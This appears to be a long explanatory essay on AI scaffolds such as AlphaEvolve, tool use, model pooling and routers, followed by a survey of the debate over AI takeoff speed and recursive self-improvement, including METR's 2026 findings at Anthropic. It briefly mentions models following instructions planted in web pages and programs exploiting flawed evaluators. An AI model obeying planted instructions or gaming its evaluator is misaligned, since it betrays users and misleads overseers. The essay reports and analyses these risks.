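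AlphaEvolve's database preserves variety as well as high scores, because a system that always edited the highest-scoring program could keep refining one mediocre idea. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), which applies the system to code for computing on encrypted data, describes two methods of preserving variety. One maintains populations that evolve independently, and the other keeps good programs of different kinds, such as short and long ones. The original system also used two language models. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced many quick suggestions, and the more capable Gemini 2.0 Pro produced fewer, better ones.

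AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a method for multiplying matrices, which are rectangular grids of numbers. Volker Strassen's 1969 method multiplies two 4 × 4 matrices with 49 multiplications of single numbers. AlphaEvolve started from a standard program that searches for such methods and improved it over many rounds, until the program found a method that uses 48 multiplications for matrices of complex numbers. The evaluator rounded every entry in a proposed method to a whole or half number before checking it, so that an approximately correct method could not pass. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, AlphaEvolve matched the best known answer in about 75% of cases and improved on it in about 20%.

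For many of these problems AlphaEvolve wrote a search program rather than the answer itself. Each program had a fixed time, such as 1,000 seconds, to improve on the best answer so far. Early programs made large gains from poor starting answers, and later ones specialised in fine adjustments.

The system can tolerate the language model's mistakes because the evaluator rejects them, so a bad suggestion wastes only the time needed to test it. Novikov and his co-authors consider it feasible to use about 100 hours of computing, spread over many machines, to evaluate a single candidate. To save time, the system can start with easy tests and run the more demanding ones only on candidates that pass.

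People also have to work out what to ask for. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve spent many months refining their goals as they discovered constraints they had not thought to state. The most serious failure in such a system occurs when the evaluator omits a requirement or contains a bug. AlphaEvolve optimizes for the evaluator's score, so a useless program can then score well, and new programs made from it may inherit its flaw. Tasks that need a person to run an experiment by hand are outside the system's scope.

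The method also works without Google's own software. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source system of the same type that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine problems.

### How reliable the verifier has to be

Repeated attempts can turn a low success rate into a high one. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, and that the attempts are independent. The chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 87%. It takes 228 attempts to raise this to 99%.

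The correct answer is useful only if the system can recognise it. A perfect verifier would do so every time. Now suppose the verifier accepts every right answer but also 5% of the wrong ones. On average, 100 attempts produce 2 right answers and 98 wrong ones. The verifier accepts both right answers and 4.9 of the wrong ones, so only 2 out of 6.9 accepted answers, or about 29%, are right. In general, if p is the chance that an attempt succeeds and f is the share of wrong answers that the verifier accepts, the share of accepted answers that are right is

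p / (p + f(1 − p))

| Wrong answers accepted | Accepted answers that are right, if 2% of attempts succeed | The same, if 20% succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 83% |
| 1% | 67% | 96% |
| 0.1% | 95% | 99.6% |

More attempts do not improve these shares. With 1,000 attempts at a 2% success rate, the verifier accepts 20 right answers and 49 wrong ones, so still only 29% of the accepted answers are right. A stricter verifier, a better generator, or a second verifier that catches different mistakes does help. If each of two verifiers accepts 5% of wrong answers, and their errors are independent, only 0.25% of wrong answers pass both, and the share of accepted answers that are right rises to 89%.

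The less often the generator succeeds, the stricter the verifier has to be. AlphaCode 2, a Google system for programming contests, generated up to a million candidate programs per problem, then filtered and scored them. If one candidate in 100,000 is right, a million independent attempts will almost certainly include a correct program. But a verifier that accepts one wrong program in 100,000 will accept about as many wrong programs as right ones.

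The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the attempts are independent, because attempts by one model tend to share the same misunderstanding. In the extreme case, a model always solves 2% of problems and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is still 2%, but 100 attempts at each problem solve no more problems than one attempt does. AlphaEvolve is designed to build each attempt on earlier ones, so the formula for independent attempts does not predict how often it will succeed.

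### A language model calls a tool

A language model on its own has no access to today's news and can make mistakes in long calculations. A scaffold can connect it to a search engine, a program that runs code, or a specialist tool. *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of ChatGPT Plus, the paid version of OpenAI's chatbot. By early 2024 it could browse the web, run Python code and call an image generator, with the language model choosing which tool to use.

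Suppose a user asks how much a salary from 2015 would be worth today after inflation. In a system of this kind, the work might go as follows:

1. The scaffold gives the model the question, a description of each tool and the format for calling it.
2. The model writes a search query in that format.
3. The scaffold recognises the query, runs the search and adds the results to the model's text.
4. The model writes a few lines of code that use the inflation figures, and the scaffold runs them and returns the result.
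5. The model writes an answer with links to its sources.

In a simpler design, called retrieval-augmented generation, the developer has the system always search a collection of documents before the model answers. According to Zaharia and his co-authors, staff at the software company Databricks found that 60% of language-model applications in businesses used some form of it. A company can update the documents without retraining the model, and can restrict each user's answers to files that the user has permission to read.

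The tool can also be a symbolic solver. AlphaGeometry, a Google DeepMind system for olympiad geometry, combines one with a language model. The solver derives facts from the diagram, but some proofs need an extra point or line. The language model suggests these additions, and the solver works out what follows from them. Because the solver's deductions are reliable, a poor suggestion wastes time but does not make the proof wrong. On a timed test, the system scored between the silver and gold medallists of the International Mathematical Olympiad.

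Each tool in a system takes time and money, so the developer has to decide how to divide both among the parts. Zaharia and his co-authors give the example of a system that must answer within 100 milliseconds, where the developer could give 20 to the search and 80 to the language model, or the reverse. The parts are also hard to improve together, because developers train a neural network by calculating how a small change to each of its numbers would affect the error, and they cannot carry that calculation through a search engine.

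A model can misuse a reliable tool. If it misreads the question, it may have a calculator work out the wrong sum, and if its search query is vague, it may get out-of-date pages. Web pages can also contain text written to look like instructions, which a model may follow. Errors accumulate over a long task. If each of ten steps has a 95% chance of success and the system cannot recover from a mistake, it completes all ten only about 60% of the time.

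### Several models work in parallel

A forecast has no verifier when it is due, so a forecasting system has to get what it can from several imperfect opinions.

GreeneiBot2, an automatic forecaster, won a tournament for such bots run by the forecasting platform Metaculus in early 2026. According to the developer's public description, which Metaculus relays, the bot first collects the open questions. It then researches each one in several ways in parallel, using the news service AskNews, two research models from the search company Perplexity, and web search with GPT-5. Other assistants open the links that define how the question will be settled, take screenshots and process them with GPT-5 or a browsing tool.

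The bot passes this research to language models, which make the forecasts. A forecast is a single probability for a yes-or-no question and a probability distribution over possible outcomes for a numerical one. The bot then checks the forecast's form against the platform's rules, but not its accuracy, and combines the results of several runs. Metaculus warns that the description does not explain why the bot did well. After surveying developers after an earlier tournament, it concluded that scaffold choices make a much larger difference when everyone uses frontier models, though how much the scaffold contributes is disputed.

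When Metaculus combines bots into a team, it takes the median of their forecasts for yes-or-no questions and averages their probability distributions for numerical ones. The median gives little weight to an extreme forecast. If five models put the chance of an event at 10%, 12%, 15%, 20% and 90%, the mean is 29% but the median is 15%. This helps if the fifth model made a mistake, but not if it was the only one to find a recent announcement about the event.

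Pooling helps because separate errors partly cancel. If each forecast has a typical error of σ, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the average of n forecasts has a typical error of

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/n)

If five forecasts each have a typical error of 10 percentage points and their errors are unrelated, their average has a typical error of about 4.5 points. If the errors have a correlation of 0.6, the figure is 8.2 points, and averaging 100 forecasts lowers it only to 7.8. Language models may well have correlated errors, since they learn from similar text and may read the same news. The developer of nostreambot, an open-source entrant in the same tournament, included the model Grok partly because its forecasts had a low correlation with the others.

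Adding weaker forecasters to a team can make its forecasts worse. Metaculus pooled forecasts from different numbers of bots, starting with the best, and found little difference between teams of two and ten. Larger teams did worse, with the decline levelling off at around 50 bots.

Pooling can also combine repeated answers from a single model. For one published test score, Google's Gemini answered each question 32 times and returned the most common answer if enough attempts agreed. Each call adds computation, though running the calls in parallel limits the delay. Voting helps only if the model is right more than half the time, at least on yes-or-no questions. Five independent voters who are each right 60% of the time produce a correct majority 68% of the time, but if each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 32% of the time. On a hard problem that a model solves in 2%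 of attempts, a vote would almost always discard the right answer that a good verifier would have found.

### A router chooses the model

Companies offer language models at very different prices, and a simple request does not need an expensive one. A router sends each request to a suitable model. FrugalGPT, a research system that Zaharia and his co-authors describe, learns from a small set of examples how to route requests through sequences of models within a budget. It could match the quality of the best single model at up to 90% lower cost, or improve on it by up to 4% at the same cost. These figures are best cases from 2024 or earlier, and models and prices have changed since.

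Some systems use several models in sequence. The cheapest model answers first, and a scoring component estimates whether the answer is good enough. If so, the user receives it. Otherwise, the system sends the request to a more capable model.

Suppose the cheap model costs 1 cent per request and the strong one 20 cents. Out of 100 requests, the cheap model answers 70 correctly and 30 incorrectly. The scorer accepts all the correct answers and 6 of the incorrect ones, and sends the other 24 requests to the strong model. The total cost is $5.80, compared with $20 for using the strong model for every request. But the system returns 6 wrong answers, and the strong model would have answered some of those requests correctly.

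The scorer does the same job as a verifier, and its errors matter for the same reason. A router that chooses before any model has answered avoids paying for two attempts, but it must judge the difficulty from the request alone, and a short question may be very hard. The developer also has to test the routing again whenever a model or its price changes. But a router can combine models with different strengths, for instance by sending programming questions to one and translations to another.

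### How tool use becomes learned behaviour

In a basic scaffold, people write the rules for using tools. They explain in the prompt when to search, and may add ordinary code that forces a search whenever a question mentions a recent date. Developers can instead train the model to use the tools. They can use supervised learning on transcripts to which someone has added good tool calls and their results, or reinforcement learning on tasks with working tools, where the model is rewarded when its final answer is right. Zaharia and his co-authors list the language models LaMDA and Toolformer, along with AlphaGeometry, as systems whose developers included tool calls in training.

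After such training, the model itself does much of what the scaffold's rules used to do. It can choose a tool, write the query and try a different one when the results are poor, without a separate instruction for each case. The scaffold must still run the tools, limit their cost and control which files and websites the model can reach. Those controls should stay outside the model, because training makes a behaviour more likely but does not guarantee it.

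Learned tool use can handle situations no one wrote a rule for, but it is harder to inspect and correct than instructions in a prompt. Removing an unwanted behavior from the model may take another round of training, whereas a developer can delete a bad line from a prompt in a minute. The model may also do worse with unfamiliar tools, or when a familiar tool changes its format.

Training adjusted AlphaGo Zero's neural network to match the moves its search chose, so the network's first guess reflected some of what the search had found by looking ahead. The finished program still searched before every move.

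## The view that machines overtake people one domain at a time

AlphaZero learned chess, shogi and Go by a single method, but its developers had to train a separate network for each game. Some researchers expect most progress in AI to look like this, with machines overtaking people in one field after another as someone does the work that each field requires. The argument has four steps:

1. Each domain needs its own data, its own feedback on what counts as a good result, and its own tests.
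2. Many people work on any valuable task, so someone has usually built a slightly worse system before a superhuman one appears.
3. Progress therefore comes from many small improvements, and a single discovery seldom changes much.
4. Machines overtake people at scattered dates, after a period of near-human performance in each domain.

If all this is right, progress is gradual both within domains and across them. But the argument draws on several people's work, and none of them defends all of it. The economist Robin Hanson and the engineer Eric Drexler give reasons to expect domains to progress separately, while the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano and the research group AI Impacts give reasons to expect few sudden jumps. Either of these claims could be right even if the other is wrong.

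### Hanson on simple tools and complex systems

Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of AI, have argued since 2008 about whether one AI system could suddenly outstrip the rest of the world. The dispute flared up again when AlphaGo Zero mastered Go without learning from human games and with a simpler design than its predecessor. In *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, Yudkowsky (2017) counted this as evidence for his side.

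Hanson replied that computer science has long produced simple, general tools that give superhuman results on particular tasks. Computers sort lists far better than people do, and linear regression, which fits a line to data, predicts better than people in many fields. Even together, these tools did not come close to human-level intelligence. Hanson regarded AlphaGo Zero's method as a valuable addition but doubted that it was the last such tool anyone would need.

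His main reason was experience with ordinary software. Programmers solve most problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and their biggest difficulty is managing the complexity. A payroll program, for example, needs only simple arithmetic, but it also needs the tax rules of every place where the company has staff. If a system able to do most jobs also needs a huge amount of detail, no team can get far ahead of everyone else by finding one missing idea.

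Hanson accepted that neither side could easily prove the other wrong. He thought the best evidence would be the complexity of systems that are both strong and broad, such as the human brain, and a program that plays one game is irrelevant to that question. He had also estimated that, at past rates, AI might take centuries to reach human level across the whole economy, which now looks far too long.

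Even if broad systems are complex, machines might overtake people in many fields at around the same time. Systems for legal and medical work might share most of their parts, so improving a shared part would improve both. Hanson's argument supports the view that machines overtake people at widely different times only if much of the detail in these systems is specific to each field, as tax rules are to payroll.

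### Drexler's AI services

Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, describes AI systems in terms of the tasks they perform for people or other programs. He calls these tasks services; examples include translation and speech recognition. Developing an AI system is also a collection of tasks, such as interpreting a client's request, suggesting a design and testing the result. As AI takes over more of these tasks, developers can produce new services faster, until the services together cover almost anything people want done. Drexler calls the result comprehensive AI services, or CAIS. His workshop slides, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (Drexler, 2019), summarise the idea as "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI".

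Drexler expects the services to remain specialised because specialisation helps with both learning and work. One person can study organic chemistry while another studies financial management, since neither needs much of the other's knowledge. A chemical company employs both, and the managers who coordinate them need only a fraction of what each one knows. He thinks the same holds for machines. Merging all the tasks into one opaque network would reproduce the division of labour inside the network, where nobody could see it.

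Drexler supports this with a translation system from 2017. A managing component sent each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks chosen from a pool of thousands. The small networks all had the same design, but during training they came to specialise in different features of grammar and meaning. The example gives Drexler only limited support, because the specialists emerged together inside one system rather than from separate projects. That makes the system closer to a general-purpose model than to a collection of independent services.

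Drexler uses a map to explain how narrow services could add up to broad ability. Every point on the map is a task, and similar tasks lie close together. Each service covers a patch of the map, called a tile. A program that recognises faces covers a small tile, and one that translates between many languages covers a larger one. The system also needs a way to match each user's request to the right service.

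Drexler suggests that a neural network could turn each task into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and do the same for each service. The system would then compare a task t with a service s by their cosine similarity:

similarity = (t · s) / (‖t‖ × ‖s‖)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists number by number and adds up the results, and the bottom removes the effect of the vectors' lengths. The similarity is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. For a task with the vector (0.8, 0.6), a service at (0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0.96, so it is a good candidate, while one at (−0.6, 0.8) has a similarity of 0. Real vectors have tens to thousands of numbers. In 2019, the Chinese company Alibaba was already using this type of search to recommend products from a catalogue of billions.

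Some tasks will not be covered by any existing service. Drexler would send those to a slower service that trains a new model for the task, and the hardest cases to a system that carries out AI research. The first user pays for the data and the training time, and afterwards there is a service for that task. The collection of services can therefore become very broad even if each one stays narrow.

This is also why Drexler sees no need for a single unified agent. Many earlier writers on advanced AI imagined one system that pursues its own long-term goals and improves itself by rewriting its own program. Drexler argues that a set of services able to develop any new service on request would provide everything useful that such an agent could. The services would also be easier to build, and developers could test each one before releasing it. A superhuman translator might need deep knowledge of history,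 chemistry and psychology, but its job is to turn one text into another, which doesn't require plans about the future of the world. Drexler expects some services to be agents with limited tasks, and he warns that people could use advanced services to build dangerous agents.

Drexler does not predict when machines will overtake people in each domain. He does not assume how quickly or in what order AI will take over research tasks, and he thinks automated research could make AI improve surprisingly fast. Services could then become superhuman in dozens of fields within a year and still be separate products. His model gives good reason to expect separate work on each domain, but much weaker reason to expect a long gap between machines overtaking people in one domain and the next.

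### Christiano on the slightly worse system

*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes Christiano as Hanson's successor as the leading defender of gradual progress. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argues that a slightly worse version of a machine is easier to build than the machine itself, so someone will probably build the worse version first. An AI slightly worse than an incredibly capable one would still transform the world, so the largest effects should follow effects that are almost as large.

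Christiano applies this view to the world economy. He predicts that output will double over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. An economy that doubles in four years grows by about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today. On the rival view, AI might have little effect on growth until one project makes a breakthrough that changes everything at once. Christiano calls his scenario slow, but he thinks the whole process might take only a few years.

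One objection is that a small change in design seems to have produced an enormous jump in ability during human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains much like ours, yet only humans build power stations. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for ability in science or engineering, and an ability that nobody is trying to improve can jump suddenly as a side effect. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to make their systems useful, and they will take each partial gain as soon as they find it.

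His answer implies that sudden jumps should be most common on tasks that few people have worked on. A company with a new idea for machine translation has to beat products that many others have spent years refining, so its lead will probably be small. Go had much less commercial value, so a jump was more likely there. But a commenter in *[Link] AlphaGo* points out that earlier programs based on tree search had reached the level of advanced amateurs. These programs were thus well inside the human range, though still far weaker than Lee Sedol.

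Christiano does not rely on Hanson's claims about complexity. He rejects many of them and thinks they distract from the stronger argument. A reader can therefore accept everything Christiano says about slightly worse systems and still expect a steadily improving general-purpose model to overtake people in many domains at about the same time.

### AI Impacts on how to measure a jump

Whether progress was sudden depends on how fast it was expected to be. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) defines a discontinuity as an advance that takes some measure of progress well above the level its past trend would predict. AI Impacts measures the size of the jump by how many years of progress at the past rate would have produced the same gain. If chess programs had been gaining 50 rating points a year and a new one was rated 500 points above the last,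 the jump would be worth ten years.

The number of years of progress a gain is worth depends on how the researcher extends the earlier trend, a choice AI Impacts says it makes by judgment. Suppose machines score 1, 2, 4 and 8 in four successive years, and the next machine scores 64. If the researcher assumes the score normally doubles each year, the gain is worth three years of progress. If the researcher instead draws a straight line from the last yearly gain of 4 points, it is worth 14 years.

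AI Impacts says large discontinuities are extremely rare across all technologies, and it knows of no convincing argument that AI is much more prone to them. It also notes that many thinkers disagree and treats the question as open. A low base rate is a good reason to demand specific evidence from anyone who predicts a jump. But this base rate is for technologies in general, few of which could help design their own successors.

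The measure also doesn't show how much warning people get before machines overtake them, which depends on how steep the trend is. AI Impacts' argument is about surprises relative to a trend. A steep trend that continues exactly as expected contains no discontinuity, yet it might take machines from beginner to superhuman in a year.

### What would count against the view

The strongest evidence against this view would be a single model that overtook the best people in many unrelated domains within months. The domains would need to differ in their data and in how people check the results. Programming and formal mathematics are a poor test because a computer can check answers in both, so a better method of training on checked answers would help with each. A model that also became superhuman at diagnosing patients, negotiating contracts and planning laboratory experiments would be much harder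 to reconcile with the view, especially if its developers had not trained it specifically for each task.

The other half of the argument would be weaker if a system surpassed the best people without a near-human system before it. Competitive programming comes close in one respect, since OpenAI went from having no model fit for AtCoder's algorithm final to winning it within a year. But its systems had already done well in the school olympiad, so there were strong predecessors, and yearly contests are too infrequent to distinguish a sudden jump from a steep rise.

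In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson says that big, "lumpy" innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view of intelligence. He would give particular weight to important differences in architecture between the brains of humans and other primates. His argument from complexity would also be weaker if AI systems kept becoming broader and more capable for many years without becoming more complicated.

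### The objection from general-purpose models

Language models are the most direct challenge to this view, because one model can now translate, write programs and answer medical questions without a separate project for each. Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, made an early version of this objection in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. He observed that GPT-2 and GPT-3, two early OpenAI language models, had a very simple standard design and a great deal of computing power, yet beat many kinds of specialised algorithms without extra training for the task.

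This barely weakens Christiano's argument, since GPT-2 and GPT-3 were themselves the slightly worse systems that came before today's models, but it seriously weakens the claim that each domain needs its own effort. In 2019 Drexler thought it would be surprising if any single network design were best for choosing Go moves, identifying faces and translating English into French. OpenAI published its first paper on GPT-2 a month after his report came out. Four years later, he acknowledged that language models had developed very differently from anything he had anticipated, though he thought his general model of how AI development is organised still fitted well.

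Defenders of the view can reply that a general-purpose model reduces the work needed in each domain but doesn't eliminate it. The Nemotron models, for example, still needed special training to do well in programming contests. Hanson could add that a language model is one more general tool, and that a business still has to supply the private records, local rules and exceptions its work depends on. Drexler can point out that the tiles on his map may be very large. On this account, the shared model makes a system fairly good at many things, but outperforming the best specialists still takes work in each field.

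But the reply weakens the case that machines will overtake people at different times in different fields. If a shared model provides most of the ability and each field needs only its own data and tests, a rich company could prepare those for fifty fields at once. Machines might then overtake people in many of them in the same year. Fields with slow feedback, such as forecasting, would probably still lag behind.

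## The view that general ability carries many domains over together

Some researchers expect a common cause, such as a better general-purpose model, to make machines better than people in many domains at about the same time. Yudkowsky bases his version of this view on the claims that a simple, general method can achieve a lot and that the gap between an ordinary person and a genius is small. The version common inside AI companies is about large models, which improve at many tasks together, including building better models. The two versions rest on different evidence, so one could be wrong even if the other is right.

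### What AlphaGo Zero did without

Hanson expected AI systems to depend on the knowledge that people in each field have built up, much of it packaged in components from specialised companies. Yudkowsky replied that Go had this kind of knowledge. Players had worked out opening sequences and tactics over centuries, and experts taught them to children. AlphaGo Zero used none of it and played better than the versions that had learned from human games. He took this as support for his old claim that "Human intelligence is crap and our accumulated skills are crap". The program didn't need a market of suppliers either. He thought that if nobody else could build one, the reason was Google's special chips or its staff's skill in using ideas that were already public.

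The speed also impressed him. By his account, Go programs went from never coming close to beating a professional to being far better than all of them in two years. Most of his case in the debate with Hanson had been about machines that improve themselves, but people designed AlphaGo Zero, and their better design was enough to produce a very fast rise. However, the two-year figure leaves out the programs' earlier climb to advanced amateur level.

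Go is unusually easy for a machine because its exact rules let a program get feedback from millions of games, whereas a medical program cannot practise on millions of patients. Yudkowsky anticipated this objection and said it must assume that the world is full of facts that even a very fast learner would struggle to discover, and that machines cannot quickly absorb what people already know about those facts. He proposed writing the assumption down and watching for evidence against it.

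Language models have since provided some evidence against the idea that machines absorb accumulated knowledge slowly. Unlike AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without records of human games, they took in human knowledge in a single training run. We can infer little from this about how quickly machines could learn things that nobody has written down, such as what an experienced nurse notices about a patient, or facts that only a long experiment can reveal.

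### A narrow human range

Yudkowsky also argues that all of humanity may occupy a short stretch of a scale of intelligence that includes mice, chimpanzees and every machine someone might build. The difference between a slow pupil and a great physicist looks enormous to people, but their brains have nearly the same design. A machine moving up the scale at a steady speed would then spend a long time below people and very little time among them. For example, if people occupied the stretch from 100 to 105 on an invented scale, a machine that started at 0 and gained 10 points a year would take ten years to reach the least able person and six more months to pass the most able.

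Yudkowsky also cites the jump in ability from chimpanzees to humans. Hanson thought this was a one-time gain from people's new ability to accumulate culture and pass it on. If he is right, a better design alone should not give machines another jump of that size. But a language model learns from the same culture, so it may gain much of the benefit Hanson had in mind.

Yudkowsky draws a subtler lesson from the fossil record. As Yudkowsky explains, the growth of our ancestors' brains is evidence that extra brain tissue was becoming more useful. A brain is costly to run, so natural selection should enlarge it only until a little more tissue costs as much as it brings in. If s is the brain's size, w the quality of its wiring, B the benefit and C the cost, growth stops where

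∂B(s, w)/∂s = dC(s)/ds

If brains keep growing while brain tissue stays equally hard to feed, each extra gram must have become more useful, presumably because of better wiring. But brains could also have grown because food became easier to get, so this inference needs independent evidence about how hard the tissue was to feed. We also cannot tell from the record how much cleverer a brain becomes when it doubles in size.

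A narrow human range is more plausible for the ability to learn than for performance on a particular task. A chess beginner and Magnus Carlsen have brains of much the same design, but practice and knowledge put about 2,000 rating points between them, and machines took around 50 years to cover that distance. AlphaGo Zero went from random moves to superhuman play in three days of training, but researchers had worked for decades before they found a design that could do it. The three days are the right measure of how long AI takes to cross the human range if the next domain needs only another training run, and the decades are the right measure if it needs another invention.

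### Returns on better minds

The idea of a machine that improves itself goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who suggested that a sufficiently advanced machine could build a smarter version of itself, which could build a smarter one still (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released*, 2013). People on each side of the debate over this idea drew opposite conclusions from the course of human evolution, the growth of computing power and the history of chess programs. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, a report published by the institute, Yudkowsky (2013) proposed that they write down curves for the return on investment in intelligence, so that each side could state which curves it thought history had ruled out.

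A very simple model shows what is at stake. Suppose human researchers raise an AI system's ability by 1 point, and the better system then helps to find a further k points. Those lead to another k² points, and so on. If k is less than 1, the total gain is

1 + k + k² + … = 1 / (1 − k)

| Feedback k | Total gain from 1 point of human effort |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 points |
| 0.5 | 2 points |
| 0.9 | 10 points |
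| 1 or more | no limit in the model |

Feedback can therefore double the pace of progress and still die out if people stop contributing. Growth sustains itself only if k is at least 1, and k may change over time. It falls if the easy discoveries run out and rises if better systems can take over more of the research.

### One training run, many tasks

The companies' version starts from how developers train general-purpose models, and does not require a narrow human range or an especially simple method. A model learns medicine, law and programming with the same adjustable numbers, and many tasks draw on the same skills, such as following a long instruction or noticing a contradiction. Training that improves one of those skills should help with other tasks that use it, which is why correlations between benchmark scores matter to this argument. The computer scientist Richard Sutton's case for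 general methods that exploit more computing power also supports this view.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that in four years models went from barely managing one coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies, with similar gains in biology, physics and mathematics. In an earlier essay, which Lockwood quotes, he described "a smooth, unyielding increase in AI's cognitive capabilities" behind the public's swings of mood. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote in November that AI was surpassing people "in domain after domain". Someone who thinks AI progresses separately in each domain could use the same phrase, since it doesn't indicate how much time passes between one domain and the next.

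Progress in AI research can speed up progress in all the other domains. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, describes how the company's own work changed. At first people wrote everything. From 2023 they copied short pieces of code from chatbots, and from 2025 agents edited whole files. By 2026 agents were running code and handing hours of work to other agents, and Anthropic's engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025. The final stage would be recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its successor without people. Anthropic said that it had not reached this stage and that reaching it was not inevitable.

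According to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, Tom Davidson of the research group Forethought thinks fewer than a hundred top researchers may be behind the biggest innovations in AI, while a company could run thousands or millions of copies of a system that matched them. In interviews, AI researchers have estimated that AI progress could speed up by a factor of two to 20. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) extends the argument to technology in general and suggests that AI able to speed up research could bring a century of progress in a few years. That last step is the least certain, because however fast researchers think, a drug trial still has to wait to see whether patients recover.

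### METR's measurements at Anthropic

The amount of code a company writes is a poor measure of progress in AI, because it can write far more without making a much better model. The best evidence on the models themselves comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. Its staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, from August to October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

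The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that the main measure, an index combining scores on many benchmarks, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), so Anthropic had made about two years of progress in one. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports that METR attributes perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though METR calls that figure uncertain and found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training by itself.

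Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method, and drops to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. The result also depends on models that Anthropic has not released. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue that progress sped up once, at Claude Mythos, and otherwise kept the same pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR itself gave reasons to think the figure is too high. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the next year look fast.

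Outsiders cannot settle these points because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts, saying the details would help others go faster. He agreed with many of METR's conclusions but wrote that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026).

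An average over benchmarks also cannot show whether performance rose in every domain or only in some. METR's work is fairly good evidence that AI speeds up AI research, but much weaker evidence that the gains spread evenly to law, medicine or laboratory work.

### Whether the feedback sustains itself

In September 2026, Amodei called on the industry to slow down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, partly because AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer. According to Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*, he thought recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen", though not yet fully autonomously. That same month, Cunningham and colleagues found in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that this feedback loop was "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, but was strengthening.

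METR's later result is compatible with them. In the simple model above, a pace that doubles entirely because of feedback corresponds to a k of only 0.5. METR's central figures are also compatible with Anthropic's earlier report that it had seen no sustained doubling of its pace that it could attribute to AI. If the pace is now 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would have raised it to about 1.7 times the old pace.

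Anthropic has since changed its position. Under its safety policy, the company applies extra safeguards once it observes or anticipates an acceleration equivalent to doubling the usual pace of progress. In a filing on 2 November, before it sold shares to the public, Anthropic warned that it might be approaching this threshold. In the 10 November version of the filing, it treated the threshold as reached, according to Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură*. Because the policy covers anticipated acceleration, the change does not show that Anthropic had measured a doubling due to AI.

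The parts of research that machines do badly may keep k below 1. Building a better model takes theory, engineering, new data and safety checks, and Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* points out that AI helps with some of these much more than others. An AI system may write all the code long before it can negotiate for a collection of scientific papers that nobody has digitised. If AI makes a share s of the work f times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole project speeds up by

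1 / ((1 − s) + s/f)

This may partly explain why Anthropic's employees, in informal polls, estimated their own productivity at about 12 times normal while the models improved only twice as fast. Speeding up 55% of the work twelvefold doubles the overall pace, and even making that 55% instantaneous would raise the pace to only 2.2 times the original. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort.

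But the list of tasks that resist automation keeps getting shorter. Designing new algorithms looked like one of the safer jobs until AlphaEvolve began doing it. METR saw no sign of a bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it was not confident, having changed its mind about bottlenecks several times during the study. Jack Clark, another co-founder of Anthropic, sees a 60% chance that an AI system will be able to create its own successor without human help by the end of 2028.

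### What the view predicts

A common cause can take machines past people in different fields at different times. Suppose a general-purpose model gains 10 points a year on some index of ability, and needs to gain another 10, 20 and 40 points to overtake people in three fields. It would do so in one, two and four years. If AI research doubled the pace, it would take six months, one year and two years. The order would stay the same, but the gap between the first field and the last would shrink from three years to eighteen months. Acceleration would therefore bring the dates closer together even if some fields remained much harder than others.

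The companies' version also predicts that a new general-purpose model will improve in fields its developers did not work on. That version would be hard to defend if each new model made large gains in programming and mathematics but improved in negotiation or medical diagnosis only slightly, or only after a project to collect data for that field. The separate claim about AI research would fail if companies automated most of their research and the pace of improvement then levelled off.

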